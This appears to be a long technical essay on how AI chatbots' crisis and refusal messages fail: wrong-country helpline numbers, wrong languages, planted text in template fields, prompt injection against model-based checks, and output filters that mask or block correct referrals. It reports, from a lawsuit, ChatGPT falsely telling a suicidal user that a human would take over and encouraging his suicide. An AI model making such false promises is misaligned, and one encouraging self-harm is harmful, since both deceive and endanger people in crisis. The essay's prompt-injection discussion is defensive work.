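A lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of Zane Shamblin describes such a message in a real conversation. Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate in Texas, died by suicide on July 25, 2025, after talking to ChatGPT for more than four hours. According to the Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026), ChatGPT had written to him weeks earlier, "i'm letting a human take over from here", and asked him to "hang tight". When Shamblin asked if it could do that, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't, and that the message "pops up automatically when stuff gets real heavy". The complaint alleges that on the last night ChatGPT promised him a human five more times in about 15 minutes,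 that only one of those messages mentioned 988, and that ChatGPT notified nobody.

The complaint is one side's account, but CNN reporters Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera also reviewed nearly 70 pages of chat logs from the final hours and excerpts from earlier months. *‘You’re not rushing. You’re just ready’* quotes the same exchange about the handoff, and cites the lawsuit for the claim that ChatGPT did not appear to offer such a feature. OpenAI told CNN that it was reviewing the filings and had updated ChatGPT's default model in early October 2025 to recognise distress better and guide people toward real-world support. The statement CNN quoted did not address the handoff message.

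It is unclear where the message came from. ChatGPT's explanation is weak evidence, because a language model often has no information about the software around it and can make up a plausible answer. Much of the message is in the lower-case style that ChatGPT used elsewhere in the conversation, so the model may have written it or rephrased a template. If the message came from a template, an operator can remove the false promise with one edit, but a model that has learned to make the promise may make it again in other words.

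A harmful-content classifier might well have caught other replies from that night, since the complaint quotes ChatGPT encouraging Shamblin to go through with his suicide. It would probably have passed the handoff message, which was kind, treated the danger as serious and offered human help. Even a judge that checked for a referral to a person might have approved it. A check could have found the fault only with information about whether anyone was there to take over.

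#### Promises about time

Software can also display a false promise because it takes the information from the wrong place. When Joshi simulated an overloaded provider, Crewroom displayed a time at which it would stop trying, but it stopped about five minutes earlier. The displayed time was based on a ten-minute deadline, but Crewroom also had a maximum of five rounds of waiting, which it reached first.

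The insurer would have a similar fault if its handoff line used the nurses' working hours while the call queue closed an hour before the end of the shift:

> A nurse from our care team can call you before 8 p.m.

At 7:30 the schedule would still list a nurse, but the queue would no longer accept the member's request. The message would look the same as a correct one, so a harmful-content classifier would pass it.

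Joshi also describes software that guesses how long a usage limit will last and then displays the guess as a fact. Crewroom's rule is to show a reset time only if the provider has stated one. The insurer could likewise name a time for a call only after somebody has booked it. Careful wording also helps, as when ChatGPT tells a user that their trusted contact *may* receive an alert, which is true whether or not the reviewers send one.

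### Text sent to software that expected data

Sometimes the reader of a replacement message is another program. The insurer's assistant might use a separate model call to produce a short label for the topic field. Since that call includes the member's question, a guardrail may block it as well and return a refusal of its own. If the software treats whatever comes back as the label, the member receives this:

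> I can't help with I'm sorry, I can't respond to that. If you are in danger, call 911. You can talk to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline on 988. A nurse from our care team can call you today.

The message is clumsy, but the telephone numbers are intact. The fault could do more damage if the software also copies the label into the notes for the nurse:

> Reason for call: I'm sorry, I can't respond to that.

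The nurse would then ring the member without knowing that she had asked about an overdose.

The Amazon listings of January 2024 are the best-known case of this fault. Tangermann found a dresser whose name began with an apology and included the explanation that the request "goes against OpenAI use policy". Similar text appeared in the listings for a bamboo lounger, a recliner and a bike pannier. Sellers had most likely asked ChatGPT for product names and uploaded the replies without reading them. A system that accepts any text as a product name will accept a refusal. OECD's *AI Refusal Messages Flood Amazon with Bizarre Product Listings* (2024) dates the incident to January 12. Amazon removed the listings and said it was improving its systems.

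A harmful-content classifier would have passed those titles, because they were polite and only their placement was odd. A format check would do better, since a program that expects a date or one topic from a fixed list can reject a sentence. But if that program then stops with an error, and it was also supposed to send the crisis message, the member may get nothing.

The reverse can happen too, when text intended for software or a model reaches a person. Among the reasons why Crewroom passed its tests but went wrong once installed, Joshi lists a sentence that was meant for the model and appeared on the user's screen. In the insurer's assistant, it might look like this:

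> Self-harm detected. Do not discuss methods. Refer the user to the crisis line for their region.

A harmful-content classifier might flag this message because it mentions self-harm and methods, but it could flag a correct crisis message for much the same reason.

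## What happens when the message assumes the wrong country or language?

The message for the member in Ohio could have every field filled and every number up to date and still be useless to a member in Leeds, where the emergency number is 999 and 988 isn't a helpline. When the software chooses a locale, it seldom has a direct record of where the member is at that moment or which language they read best, so it infers both from other data. If it infers wrongly, the member receives a fluent, harmless message meant for a different country or language.

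### How software infers a locale

Each member's account with the insurer lists a policy country and perhaps a preferred language. The country reliably shows where the member bought the policy, but it stays the same when she travels. The preferred language may be a default that she never changed.

Her phone also sends a language setting, often with a region attached, such as "en-US" for American English. The region doesn't reliably show which country the user is in. Some people in Leeds and Perth leave their phones on American English, and they would all get 988 if developers treated the region as the country. The setting also fails people whose language the phone doesn't offer. A Californian who speaks Mixtec, an indigenous Mexican language, has probably set the phone to Spanish or English, and may read neither well.

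Commercial databases match the network address of an internet connection to a country. This usually works for home connections but fails for people who use a VPN, a service that routes their traffic through a computer somewhere else. If an employee in Leeds works through a company VPN in Chicago, she appears to be in the United States. Roaming can have the same effect, because mobile operators often route a traveller's data back through the home network before it reaches the internet. The phone's positioning avoids both problems, but only if the member has let the app use it.

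The member's own message can override all of this. If she mentions that she is in a hotel in Leeds, the software should use British numbers whatever the other signals suggest. But it needs a way to extract the place from her message, and place names can be ambiguous. "I'm in Perth" could mean Australia or Scotland. The language she writes in is a good guide to the language of the reply, but poor evidence of her country.

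A Spanish speaker in Texas, for example, needs a message in Spanish with American numbers. If the insurer stores one complete message per language, whoever wrote the Spanish one had to pick a country. If they picked Spain, she gets this:

> No puedo ayudar con preguntas sobre sobredosis. Si estás en peligro, llama al 112.

The Spanish is fine, but the emergency number in Texas is 911. Looking up the wording by language and the numbers by country is safer. With three countries and five languages, the insurer would maintain five texts and three sets of numbers instead of fifteen complete messages, and could update a number in one place. The other fields need translating too. If the topic comes from a guardrail category with an English name, the first sentence becomes "No puedo ayudar con questions about overdose."

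### Two tests of where chatbots send people

Wojciech Pichowicz, Marek Kotas and Patryk Piotrowski of Wroclaw Medical University in Poland tested 29 chatbots and published the results in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025. Twenty-four were for mental health care and five, including ChatGPT and Gemini, were general-purpose, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026). The researchers based their prompts on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a common tool for assessing suicide risk, and sent them in order of increasing danger. They began with a user who felt very depressed and ended with one about to take a bottle of pills, according to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*.

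The researchers checked whether each chatbot gave the correct emergency number, recommended a specialist, was clear about its own limits and reacted consistently. They graded each one as adequate, marginal or inadequate, depending on whether and how it intervened. A marginal chatbot's intervention was lacking, but the researchers did not think it would make the risk worse. They graded none as adequate, 15 as marginal and 14 as inadequate.

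Twenty-three of the 29 chatbots advised the user to seek emergency care, but 18 of those first gave numbers for another country, mostly American ones. So at most five gave the right number at the first attempt. Even after being told where the user was, only just over half of the chatbots gave the proper emergency number, according to Wroclaw Medical University.

Elbarbary and colleagues write in their review that the 14 inadequate chatbots failed entirely to redirect suicidal users to emergency services. That is hard to reconcile with Scienceline's figures, in which only six gave no such advice. Referring users to services in the wrong country was a much more common fault.

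In December 2025 The Verge published Hart's *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, an informal test that included more of the best-known products. Hart, a reporter in London, sent several chatbots the same message, which mentioned thoughts of self-harm and asked for a crisis line number.

| Chatbot | What Hart received in London |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gemini | Correct British services at the first attempt |
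| Claude, Character.AI, DeepSeek | American crisis lines, in some cases with a few international numbers or a question about location |
| Meta AI | Repeated refusals, then resources for Florida once Hart removed the mention of self-harm |
| Grok | A refusal that pointed to an international suicide prevention association |
| Replika | A cheerful reply that ignored the disclosure, then British resources when Hart repeated the request |
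| Earkick, Therachat | A list of American numbers only |
| Ash | The American 988 line; in a later test, also a pop-up with British resources |

When Hart used a VPN, ChatGPT and Gemini also gave numbers for whichever country it was set to. Hart treats this as a success, and it shows that both products respond to location. But it also suggests that a Londoner whose VPN ran through New York would get American numbers.

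When Hart asked, the chatbots from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could all identify the location correctly, but Meta AI and Claude had given American resources. In the later test, Ash's pop-up was right but the text of its reply was still wrong, so someone in distress would have had to choose between them.

The chatbots Hart tested gave suitable resources once they were told the user was in the UK, a better result than Pichowicz's team got. The difference may come from the products, since most of Pichowicz's were specialised mental health apps. Some of the faults have also since disappeared. Meta told The Verge that it had fixed a technical error, and Hart got local resources from Meta AI on a second try.

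Neither Pichowicz's team nor Hart separated templates from replies that a model wrote. Their tests show that users get numbers for the wrong country, but not how often templates cause this. The closest thing to evidence about templates is a comment from Earkick's cofounder, Karin Andrea Stephan, who told Hart that the web app defaults to American contacts when it has no location. An operator can easily build the same default into a lookup table. It would be better to set no default country and, when the location is unknown, to send a message that asks for it and links to an international directory.

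### An Australian member in Britain

Suppose that the member from Perth, in Australia, is staying in Leeds. At nine o'clock on a December evening she asks the insurer's assistant how much of her medication would be fatal, and the guardrail fires. If the insurer chooses the numbers by account country, she gets this:

> If you are in danger, call 000. You can talk to Lifeline on 13 11 14.

Both numbers are correct in Australia, but 000 is not the emergency number in Britain, and Australian numbers that begin with 13 often don't connect from abroad. The wrong emergency number is the more dangerous mistake if she has already taken the tablets. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* advises people who need immediate medical attention, such as after an overdose, to call an emergency service rather than a crisis line.

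The account country is still the right one to use for the handoff line, because the Australian nurses have her records. It is five in the morning in Perth, so the software should leave the line out if no nurse is on duty.

If the insurer uses her current location instead, she gets 999 and a British helpline such as the Samaritans. But if the software uses the British row of its table for the whole message, she may also get a promise of a call from British nurses who have no record of her. The emergency number and helpline should depend on where she is, and the handoff line on her account, so the software can't use a single locale for the whole message.

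This rule also depends on how the software finds her location. If she is roaming on her Australian SIM card, her network address may still be Australian, in which case she would get 000 again. Comparing that address with her account would not reveal the error, because both would point to Australia.

The third option is to ask her. Experts told Hart that a question about location would have been more useful at the start than after a wrong answer. But Ashleigh Golden, chief clinical officer of the health technology company Wayhaven, warned that people in acute distress may not be able to troubleshoot and may give up. Even a short question is an obstacle, and if the member doesn't answer it, she gets no number.

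The insurer can get most of the benefit of asking without making her wait. It can always name the country next to the number, so that she can see when the software has guessed wrong. If the signals disagree, it can offer both countries and ask at the end:

> If you are in danger, call 999 in the UK or 000 in Australia. If you are somewhere else, reply with the name of the country.

This message is longer than one for a single country, and Golden recommends offering only a few options. Including two labelled numbers still seems reasonable to avoid sending her to the wrong one. The insurer must also make sure that the assistant answers a reply such as "Ireland" with the Irish numbers instead of treating it as the start of a new conversation.

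### When a directory supplies the number

Few companies can keep track of helplines in every country, so some AI companies get them from a directory. According to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired ThroughLine, a startup with a network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries.

In ChatGPT, users can reach a local helpline with one click. In Claude, a detection system separate from the model triggers a banner, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. Both companies choose resources based on the user's location, but neither explains on its help page how it determines that location.

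A directory does a lot to prevent outdated numbers. ThroughLine's *API* offers developers only "verified" helplines, which have a direct relationship with the company and have confirmed that their details are accurate. According to ThroughLine's *General*, the company regularly repeats this verification, tests selected phone numbers and links, and scores each service on a nine-point system before including it.

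But the directory relies on the operator to supply the country. ThroughLine's */v2/helplines* specification requires a country code in every request. If the insurer sends Australia's code for the member in Leeds, it will get a list of verified, up-to-date Australian helplines. The verification doesn't cover whether the member can use them.

The insurer's own code also has to choose from the results. The request can specify a topic or a contact method but not a language, so the code has to use each record's list of supported languages, and whether the helpline provides interpretation, to find one that suits the Spanish speaker in Texas. It also has to compare the helpline's opening hours with the current time in the right time zone. The country's emergency number is optional in the record, so a template that relies on it could end up with an empty field.

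The directory returns an error instead of a helpline if the request has no country code, names a country outside the insurer's subscription, or exceeds the daily limit. The insurer needs stored helpline numbers for these cases. An empty result may also be correct, because some countries have few or no helplines. ThroughLine says that only a quarter of countries with fewer than a million people have one, and that up to 52 countries have legal restrictions on suicide, which can also limit such services. The template therefore has to make sense without its helpline sentence.

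The insurer should also be careful with test data. The free test environment covers only the United States and New Zealand, according to ThroughLine's *Overview*, so developers can't use it to test the British or Australian messages. The sample record in ThroughLine's technical documentation lists the Crisis Text Line, an American text message service, with 1-800-273-8255, the old number of the 988 Lifeline. The record is only an example, but a developer who copied it into a table of backup numbers would give members the wrong name for the service they were calling.

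### Replies in a language the user did not write in

Some models refuse in English whatever language the user writes in. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested several openly available models in 12 European languages. Each language had 1,400 harmful requests, spread evenly over 14 categories that included suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had the most thorough safety training and gave a harmful answer at most 2% of the time. It almost always replied with the same English sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Mistral's models sometimes switched to English too, while the Qwen and Llama models tended to keep to the user's language.

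Training may be part of the cause. Krasnodębska and colleagues took two Llama models that other developers had modified to remove their tendency to refuse, and trained them to refuse again. When they trained the smaller model on English examples alone, the share of replies in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The larger model almost always replied in the user's language. The researchers argue that safety tests should measure the language of the reply as well as its harmfulness, since a model can do very well on one and badly on the other.

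The models wrote these refusals themselves, and the study did not cover crisis referrals. Stored messages avoid the problem if somebody has translated them and the software picks the right one. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails has an option that detects the language of the user's message and refuses in that language. According to NVIDIA's *Content Safety*, the option supports nine languages and uses English for all others. Developers can replace the standard refusal in each language with their own text.

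The option stores one text per language, with no setting for the country, so the insurer could run into trouble if it put its crisis referral there. Pouyanpi (2025), the NVIDIA toolkit developer who wrote the feature, confirmed that the detector returns "zh" for Chinese, without a region, and concluded that regional variants needed no handling. That is reasonable for "I can't respond to that", but users in Ohio, Leeds and Perth would all get the same English text, so it could not safely contain a telephone number for just one of those places.

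A partial translation can leave members who write in a supported language worse off than those who write in an unsupported one. Suppose the insurer writes its own referral in English and Spanish only, with a link to an international directory. A member who writes in Polish, which the option doesn't support, gets the insurer's English text and can follow the link. A member who writes in French gets NVIDIA's standard French refusal, which contains no referral, because the software uses the built-in text for any supported language that the developer hasn't customised. To avoid this, the insurer has to supply its text in all nine supported languages.

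In Pouyanpi's tests, the language detector identified the right language for 99.71% of 40,500 texts and 99.35% of a second set of 336,283. Most of the errors came from single words, text that mixed languages, and similar languages such as Spanish and Galician or Hindi and Marathi. Someone in crisis may well write one word, or switch languages halfway through a sentence. The detector also checks only the first 80 characters by default, so it can miss a change of language later in a long message.

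The tests used only the nine supported languages, so they left out the people for whom the fallback matters most. A member who writes in Galician gets English if the detector identifies the language correctly, but if it mistakes her message for Spanish, she gets Spanish, which nearly all Galician speakers can read. The insurer would do better to choose a fallback for each unsupported language, such as Spanish for Galician, than to use English for everyone.

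If the text is available only in English, the software can at least show a notice about this in the reader's language. OpenAI's help page on crisis helplines, when requested in German, shows a German notice that the article isn't available in that language yet, followed by the English version. A crisis message could likewise put one translated line above the English text, with the phone number at the very top because people can read the digits whatever language they speak.

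## How can untrusted text get into a safety message?

Someone at the insurer approved the template's fixed text but not the values that the software inserts into its fields, and the member can't tell the two apart. If a value comes from a user, a document, a tool or a model, part of the insurer's official message comes from outside the insurer. Whoever wrote that part may be hostile, whereas an unfilled field or a number for the wrong country is usually an accident.

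### The insurer's template, field by field

The topic field is the most exposed. If its value comes from the member's own words instead of the guardrail's category, the software copies part of the request it has just blocked into a message from the insurer:

> I can't help with how much of my medication would be fatal.

This is tactless, but it can't deceive her because she wrote it. The risk is greater when the words belong to someone else. Suppose she pastes in a letter about a refund and a guardrail for financial advice fires. If the software takes the topic from the letter, she might get this:

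> I can't help with your refund. Call our claims team on [a number from the letter].

The second sentence comes from the letter but reads like the insurer's own advice.

The template has no field for a name, but many operators would add a greeting such as "Hi {first_name}". The member may have typed her own name, or a relative may have typed it when buying a family policy. Unless the software restricts the field, someone could type a link into it, and some chat programs would make that link tappable.

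The emergency number, helpline name and helpline number come from the insurer's table, so outsiders can't influence them as long as the table has the right row. The danger arises when the row is missing, because a developer who wants to cover every country might have the software search the web for a local crisis line. Malwarebytes' *Real Apple notifications are being used to drive tech support scams* (2026) advises people never to call a number they find in sponsored search results. That advice is about fraud in general and doesn't show that anyone advertises fake crisis lines. But a fraudster's number has the same format as a charity's, and a member who called a fraudster might be asked about her bank card instead of getting help.

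If the software copies text from the insurer's staff schedule into the handoff line, a note meant for colleagues could reach a member, even though the staff are not attackers.

### People, browsers and models as readers

The harm that untrusted text can do depends on who or what reads it. Suppose the software copies the member's request into the notes for the nurse, under "Reason for call".

The nurse is a person, so the risk is that she believes something false. She might ring a number in the notes because she assumes the insurer's system put it there.

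The nurse probably opens the notes in a browser. Browsers and mail programs interpret certain characters as markup, which controls how text appears and what it does. If the software inserts the request without precautions, markup in it could become a link or an image, or even run code. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a software security nonprofit, covers this risk in its *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet*.

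The insurer might also have a language model summarise the notes. The model receives both its instructions and the notes as text, and may follow a sentence in the notes that it should only summarise. Security specialists call this prompt injection. OWASP (2026) ranked it first in the list of risks to language model applications it published in August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* quotes the list as placing the risk "everywhere a model reads untrusted input", and notes that it kept first place despite low incident counts.

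If the downstream check is a language model, as in LangChain's example, it can be vulnerable to prompt injection. It reads the replacement message with its field values included, so text in a field could influence its verdict. Ordinary code that compares telephone numbers with a list does not have this weakness. The main model may also read the message on the next turn, as part of the conversation history.

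### Genuine alerts with planted text

Several companies outside AI have sent genuine notifications that contained a stranger's text. In April 2026, Malwarebytes described a scam that used Apple's security alerts. Apple emails customers when their account details change, and the email includes the account holder's name. Scammers created accounts with a scam message in the name fields and got the resulting alerts delivered to other people. These were real Apple emails that appeared to report an $899 purchase and gave a phone number to call. BleepingComputer, the news site that reported the scheme, reproduced it with a test account.

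A careful reader could have noticed that the heading was about account information, not a purchase, and that the scam text appeared where a name should have been, but someone in crisis is unlikely to read that carefully.

The trading platform Robinhood had a similar problem in 2026, but with markup. Its automatic emails about new accounts gave the time, network address, device and approximate location, according to TechRadar's *Hackers exploit Robinhood account creation tool to launch worrying phishing scam*. Attackers put HTML, the markup language of web pages, in the device field. Kovacs explains in *Robinhood Vulnerability Exploited for Phishing Attacks* that Robinhood's software did not clean the field, so the emails contained working links to a phishing site. Robinhood said the attackers had abused its account creation process and had not breached its systems.

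A device name looks like it comes from a machine, so a developer can easily forget that a person may control it. The insurer could make the same mistake with a phone's settings or a tool's output.

*Parasitizing trust* (Brown, 2026), a report for Cisco's security research group Talos, describes two campaigns that used order confirmations from Staples and Dell. Talos observed about 1,400 of these messages. Each reported an expensive purchase and had the word "Helpline" and a telephone number where the address should have been. The messages were not security alerts, but like a crisis referral, they offered a helpline number to someone who was alarmed and wanted to act quickly.

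The Apple, Robinhood and retail emails all passed the standard authentication checks because they came from the companies' own systems. Zorz (2026), in *Attackers abuse legitimate platforms to deliver phishing emails that pass authentication checks*, notes that these checks confirm where a message came from but not whether its content is safe. An operator similarly mistakes a trusted source for safe content if it skips later checks on a replacement message because the message came from an approved template, but doesn't control what goes into the template's fields.

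None of these cases involved an AI guardrail, and they don't show how often planted text reaches users of AI products. Talos counted more than 25 abused platforms in a year, including some related to AI, but that count covers many kinds of messages.

The recipient is also different. These scams worked because the attackers could get a company to write to someone else. A refusal in a chat normally goes back to the person who made the request, so an attacker can't easily use it to reach a victim unless the software has also processed a document or web page.

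Alerts to third parties are much closer to the Apple and Robinhood cases. OpenAI's alerts to trusted contacts leave out the conversation, which protects the user's privacy and removes the largest source of untrusted text. But an alert like this has to identify the user, and if it uses a name the user typed, the operator needs to restrict what that name can contain.

### Refusals that repeat the request

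A bounce notice is an automatic email reporting that a mail system could not or would not deliver a message, and it may include that message. Zorz describes one that contained a fake file-sharing invitation. The Talos researchers argued that people are more likely to act on such a notice because they think system errors are harmless.

This email case is the most similar to a topic field that repeats the blocked request. It shows that an automatic notice can deliver the same text that the system refused or failed to deliver, but not that chatbot users would trust a refusal in the same way.

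A security product's block page can have the same fault. When the product blocks a web page, it may display the address or search term that caused the block. If it inserts that text without encoding it, the browser will interpret any markup in it, even though the product has already recognised the request as dangerous.

The same could happen to a chatbot that displays its refusals on a web page. A plain text message is less risky because the phone doesn't interpret HTML, though it may still turn a web address into a link. In both cases, the refusal seldom needs to quote the request, since the user can usually see what they wrote.

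### When a model rephrases the approved text

Outside text can affect only the fields in an ordinary template, but it can affect every word if a model rewrites the whole message. Rasa's rephraser, for example, also gives the model the conversation, so a sentence in a letter the member pasted in could lead the model to change the helpline number or leave it out.

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends treating a model like any other user, because whoever writes the prompt can influence the output. Developers should therefore validate and encode the model's text before passing it on. In one of OWASP's examples, software puts model text into an email template without doing either, which can lead to phishing. The risk is still on the 2026 list, in tenth place, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

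For the member in Ohio, an attack is less likely than the model dropping a sentence or changing its meaning by mistake. The insurer can reduce both risks by having the model write only a one-sentence acknowledgement and having ordinary code add the numbers from the table. The acknowledgement could still do harm, for instance by telling her she doesn't need to call anyone. If the insurer lets a model rephrase the whole message, a downstream check has to cover many more possible problems than it would with a fixed text.

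### Defences, from strongest to weakest

The strongest defences keep untrusted text out of the message. The weaker ones let it in and try to make it harmless.

#### 1. No free-text fields

Robinhood fixed its emails by removing the abused field, according to SC Media. This stops misleading words, markup and instructions to a model from entering through that field, without having to recognise an attack. But customers also lose the device name, which can help them judge whether a login was their own. The insurer would lose very little by replacing "I can't help with {topic}" with "I can't help with this request."

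#### 2. Values from a closed list

If the insurer wants to keep the topic, it can write a dozen approved phrases and allow no others. A model can still choose among them, as long as the software accepts only an exact match and inserts its own stored copy. Hostile text might then make the model pick the wrong phrase, but it could not add a new one.

The archived OWASP page *Data Validation (Code Review)* ranks exact matching against a finite list above looser methods, such as accepting anything that fits a pattern or rejecting known bad values. A list of bad values becomes outdated when attackers find new ones. OWASP's *Validate All Inputs* also advises developers to prefer lists of what is allowed and to reject any input that fails validation. In a crisis message, the software should reject an invalid topic but still send the message, because the member needs the telephone number either way.

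#### 3. Limits on type and length

A closed list can't hold every member's name, but the insurer can limit the name field's length and allow only characters that occur in names. Zorz reports that Talos recommends rejecting or flagging telephone numbers, links, markup and urgent support language in fields where they don't belong.

These limits help, but attackers can work within them. Apple's name fields were each too short for the whole scam message, so the scammers split it between the first and last names, according to TechRepublic's *New Apple Phishing Scam Uses Fake $899 iPhone Purchase Alert*. The fake helpline entries in the Dell and Staples emails were about 20 characters long, no longer than many full names.

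Limits that are too strict exclude real people. OWASP's *5.3.1 Output encoding is relevant for the interpreter and context required* gives O'Hara and the Japanese ねこ as examples of names that software has to handle. The apostrophe in O'Hara is legitimate but has a special meaning in some programming languages. MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, uses a surname to show why validation is not always enough for free text.

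A type check can confirm a telephone number's format but not its owner, so a fraudster's number from a web search would pass. The insurer has to compare each number with an approved list, which is the second defence.

#### 4. Encoding for the channel

Encoding replaces special characters with codes so that a program displays them as ordinary text instead of interpreting them as markup. In HTML, for example, `<` becomes `&lt;`. If Robinhood had encoded the device name, its customers would have seen strange-looking text instead of a working link.

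The right encoding depends on where the text will appear. If the insurer encodes O'Hara for a web page but sends it as a text message, the greeting may read `O&#x27;Hara`. The software should encode values when it renders the message, after the channel is set. OWASP's cheat sheet warns against relying on one central filter to encode everything, because such a filter lacks information about where each value will appear. A general-purpose guardrail often lacks that information too.

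OWASP warns that changing HTML after cleaning it can undo the protection. So if a downstream check masks or rewrites part of the message, the software should clean and encode the text after that check.

OWASP's archived page says the weakest approach is to accept any input and rely on encoding alone. The current cheat sheet recommends encoding in all circumstances. These positions are compatible because encoding deals well with markup but does nothing about misleading words. It would not have stopped the Apple scam, which was written in plain language. It also doesn't reliably stop a language model from following instructions in a field, since the model can still read them.

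#### 5. A final scan

The last defence is to scan the finished message. Zorz reports that Talos recommends this for email, in addition to validating the fields. A scan can catch mistakes in the other defences, such as when a developer adds a new channel and forgets the encoding. It can also find text that is harmless in each field but misleading when the fields appear together, as in the Apple emails.

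The scan comes last because by then the software has mixed trusted and untrusted words, and the scan can't reliably tell them apart. *Misuse of legitimate Apple notifications* explains that the Apple emails contained no malicious link or attachment for a scanner to detect. A harmful-content classifier would probably have missed the scam too. A narrower scan that compares every phone number and link with the approved ones would do better, and it would have caught the fake helplines in the order confirmations.

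#### Why the first two leave little for a later check

If the insurer uses no free-text fields, or fills every field from a closed list, it can work out every message the template could produce. Twelve topics, three countries, five languages and an optional handoff line give 12 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 360 messages. Software can generate all of them before release and check each number, and people who know the languages can read them.

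A later check for planted text would then have almost nothing to find, because outsiders cannot add words to any of the 360 messages. The software could still choose the wrong message, or a number could go out of date, but a scan for links, markup or hostile instructions would not detect either problem.

The insurer still has to protect the table. Anyone who can edit it could change the crisis line for a whole country, and a later check that compares the message with the same table would approve the new number. To prevent this, the insurer should limit who can edit the table and require a second person to approve each change.

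## How can a later check damage a correct safety message?

If the insurer's staff have read all 360 messages before release, a later check will find few mistakes but can still block or alter a correct message. This is the main argument for letting replacement messages skip later checks, and it applies even to checks that work well on a model's answers. Most output checks look for dangerous topics or personal details, so they can flag a good crisis message, which names the danger and gives contact details.

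### Filters that block their own refusals

As described earlier, the word filter in NVIDIA's tutorial bans "proprietary" but never checks its own refusal, which contains the word. If it did, this would happen:

1. The model writes a sentence about the company's proprietary information.
2. The filter converts the sentence to lower case, finds "proprietary" and reports a match.
3. The software sends "I cannot talk about proprietary technology."
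4. The filter converts the refusal to lower case, finds "proprietary" and reports a match.
5. The software sends the same refusal, and the process returns to step 4.

Nothing changes between rounds, so the loop can't end by itself. If the software limits the number of rounds or the time, the loop will stop, and the user will probably get an error or nothing.

Software that runs each filter only once avoids the loop, and a single filter would then just replace its refusal with an identical copy. Two filters can do more harm. Suppose the insurer reuses NVIDIA's code, which looks for banned terms anywhere in the text, even inside longer words. One of its filters covers medication and bans "dose". The crisis message for the member in Ohio begins "I can't help with questions about overdose", so the medication filter finds "dose" inside "overdose" and replaces the message with its own:

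> I can't give advice about doses. Please ask your doctor or pharmacist at your next appointment.

She has now lost both the emergency number and the helpline. If a self-harm filter that bans "harm" ran next, it would find that word inside "pharmacist" and restore the crisis message. If the filters kept running, they would keep replacing each other's messages, and the message she received would depend on which filter ran last.

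The insurer could fix both errors by matching whole words only. That wouldn't help with the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, because any filter that bans "suicide" will block the service's full name. The insurer could write "988 Lifeline" instead, but that wouldn't tell her what the line is for. It makes more sense to exempt approved messages from word lists written for a model's answers.

### Filters that remove contact details

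Operators use personal-data filters to stop a model from revealing private information, such as another customer's telephone number. These filters can misclassify a helpline's number as private. The table compares three products and draws on LangChain's guide, AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* (PII is personally identifiable information) and Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions*.

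| Product | Helpline details it can remove | Default behaviour | What the member sees after a removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Web and email addresses; telephone numbers only if the developer writes a pattern for them | Checks the user's messages but not the model's output | `[REDACTED_URL]` |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Telephone numbers and web, email and street addresses | Removes nothing until the operator selects a type of data | `{PHONE}`, or a different message if the operator chose to block |
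| Guardrails AI | Email addresses, in the company's example | Records the finding and leaves the text unchanged | `<EMAIL_ADDRESS>` |

None of the three removes a helpline's details from the output by default. But an insurer has good reasons to filter its output, and Bedrock's console lets an operator add every type of personal data at once, with the same action for all of them. If the insurer chose masking this way and then ran its crisis messages through the guardrail, the member in Perth might get this:

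> If you are in danger, call 000. You can talk to Lifeline on {PHONE}.

The tag looks like an unfilled field, so a developer might waste time looking for the fault in the helpline table, where the number is correct. The masking is also hard to predict, because Bedrock's filter is a machine learning model that relies on context, and AWS warns that it works less well on single words and short phrases. It might mask one number and leave the next. Turning off the telephone type may not prevent the masking, because the filter also looks for American bank account numbers, which typically have 10 to 12 digits, as do many telephone numbers.

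The insurer can set Bedrock to mask telephone numbers in members' messages but not in the output. The filter would then no longer stop the model from revealing a private number. Ideally, it would mask every number except the approved ones. This is difficult with Bedrock's custom patterns because they don't support "lookaround", a common way to write exceptions into a pattern, so the insurer would probably need its own code.

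In LangChain, whether the filter removes a web address can depend on how someone typed it. LangChain's *detect_url* describes a detector that searches for a pattern and then validates the match. According to the source code reproduced by Supermodel Tools, an address without "http" counts as a URL only if it starts with "www." or contains a slash. The filter would therefore leave the address alone if the insurer gave only a crisis service's domain name, but would start removing it if someone later changed it to the address of the service's chat page, which would normally contain a slash.

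The tags in Guardrails AI's example cause a different problem, because browsers read angle brackets as markup. If the insurer's web page doesn't encode the text, the browser will treat `<EMAIL_ADDRESS>` as an unknown tag and display nothing, so the member sees "You can write to ."

Guardrails AI's option to ask the model for a new answer doesn't solve this either. In the company's example, a user asks for a made-up person with an email address. After one retry, the model's answer has tags in place of the name and email address and passes the check. A retry could likewise remove the contact details from a crisis referral, which would then pass.

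### A false alarm that stops the search for a helpline

Suppose the insurer's model calls a tool to look up helplines in an online directory. It often writes no text for the user at that step, and NVIDIA warns that some of its model-based output checks may flag the empty message.

Blocking a correct safety message does more harm than sending an unnecessary warning. When an output check in NVIDIA's LangChain add-on blocks a message, the add-on replaces it with a policy notice that has no tool call, and the agent finishes without looking up the helpline. The member receives "I cannot provide this response due to content policy."

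NVIDIA's workaround is to turn off output checks. NVIDIA cautions that this also removes protection against harmful content returned by tools, since the input checks don't examine tool results. A narrower fix would be to skip output checks only when a message has no text and contains a tool call. The final message would still go through them.

### How often do safety classifiers reject correct messages?

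Nobody appears to have published how often a safety classifier rejects a correct refusal or crisis referral, which would be the most useful number here. The closest work is *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), which describes a guardrail for mental health chatbots built around four rules. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalised the rules. One rule requires the reply to include a crisis resource if the user is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm.

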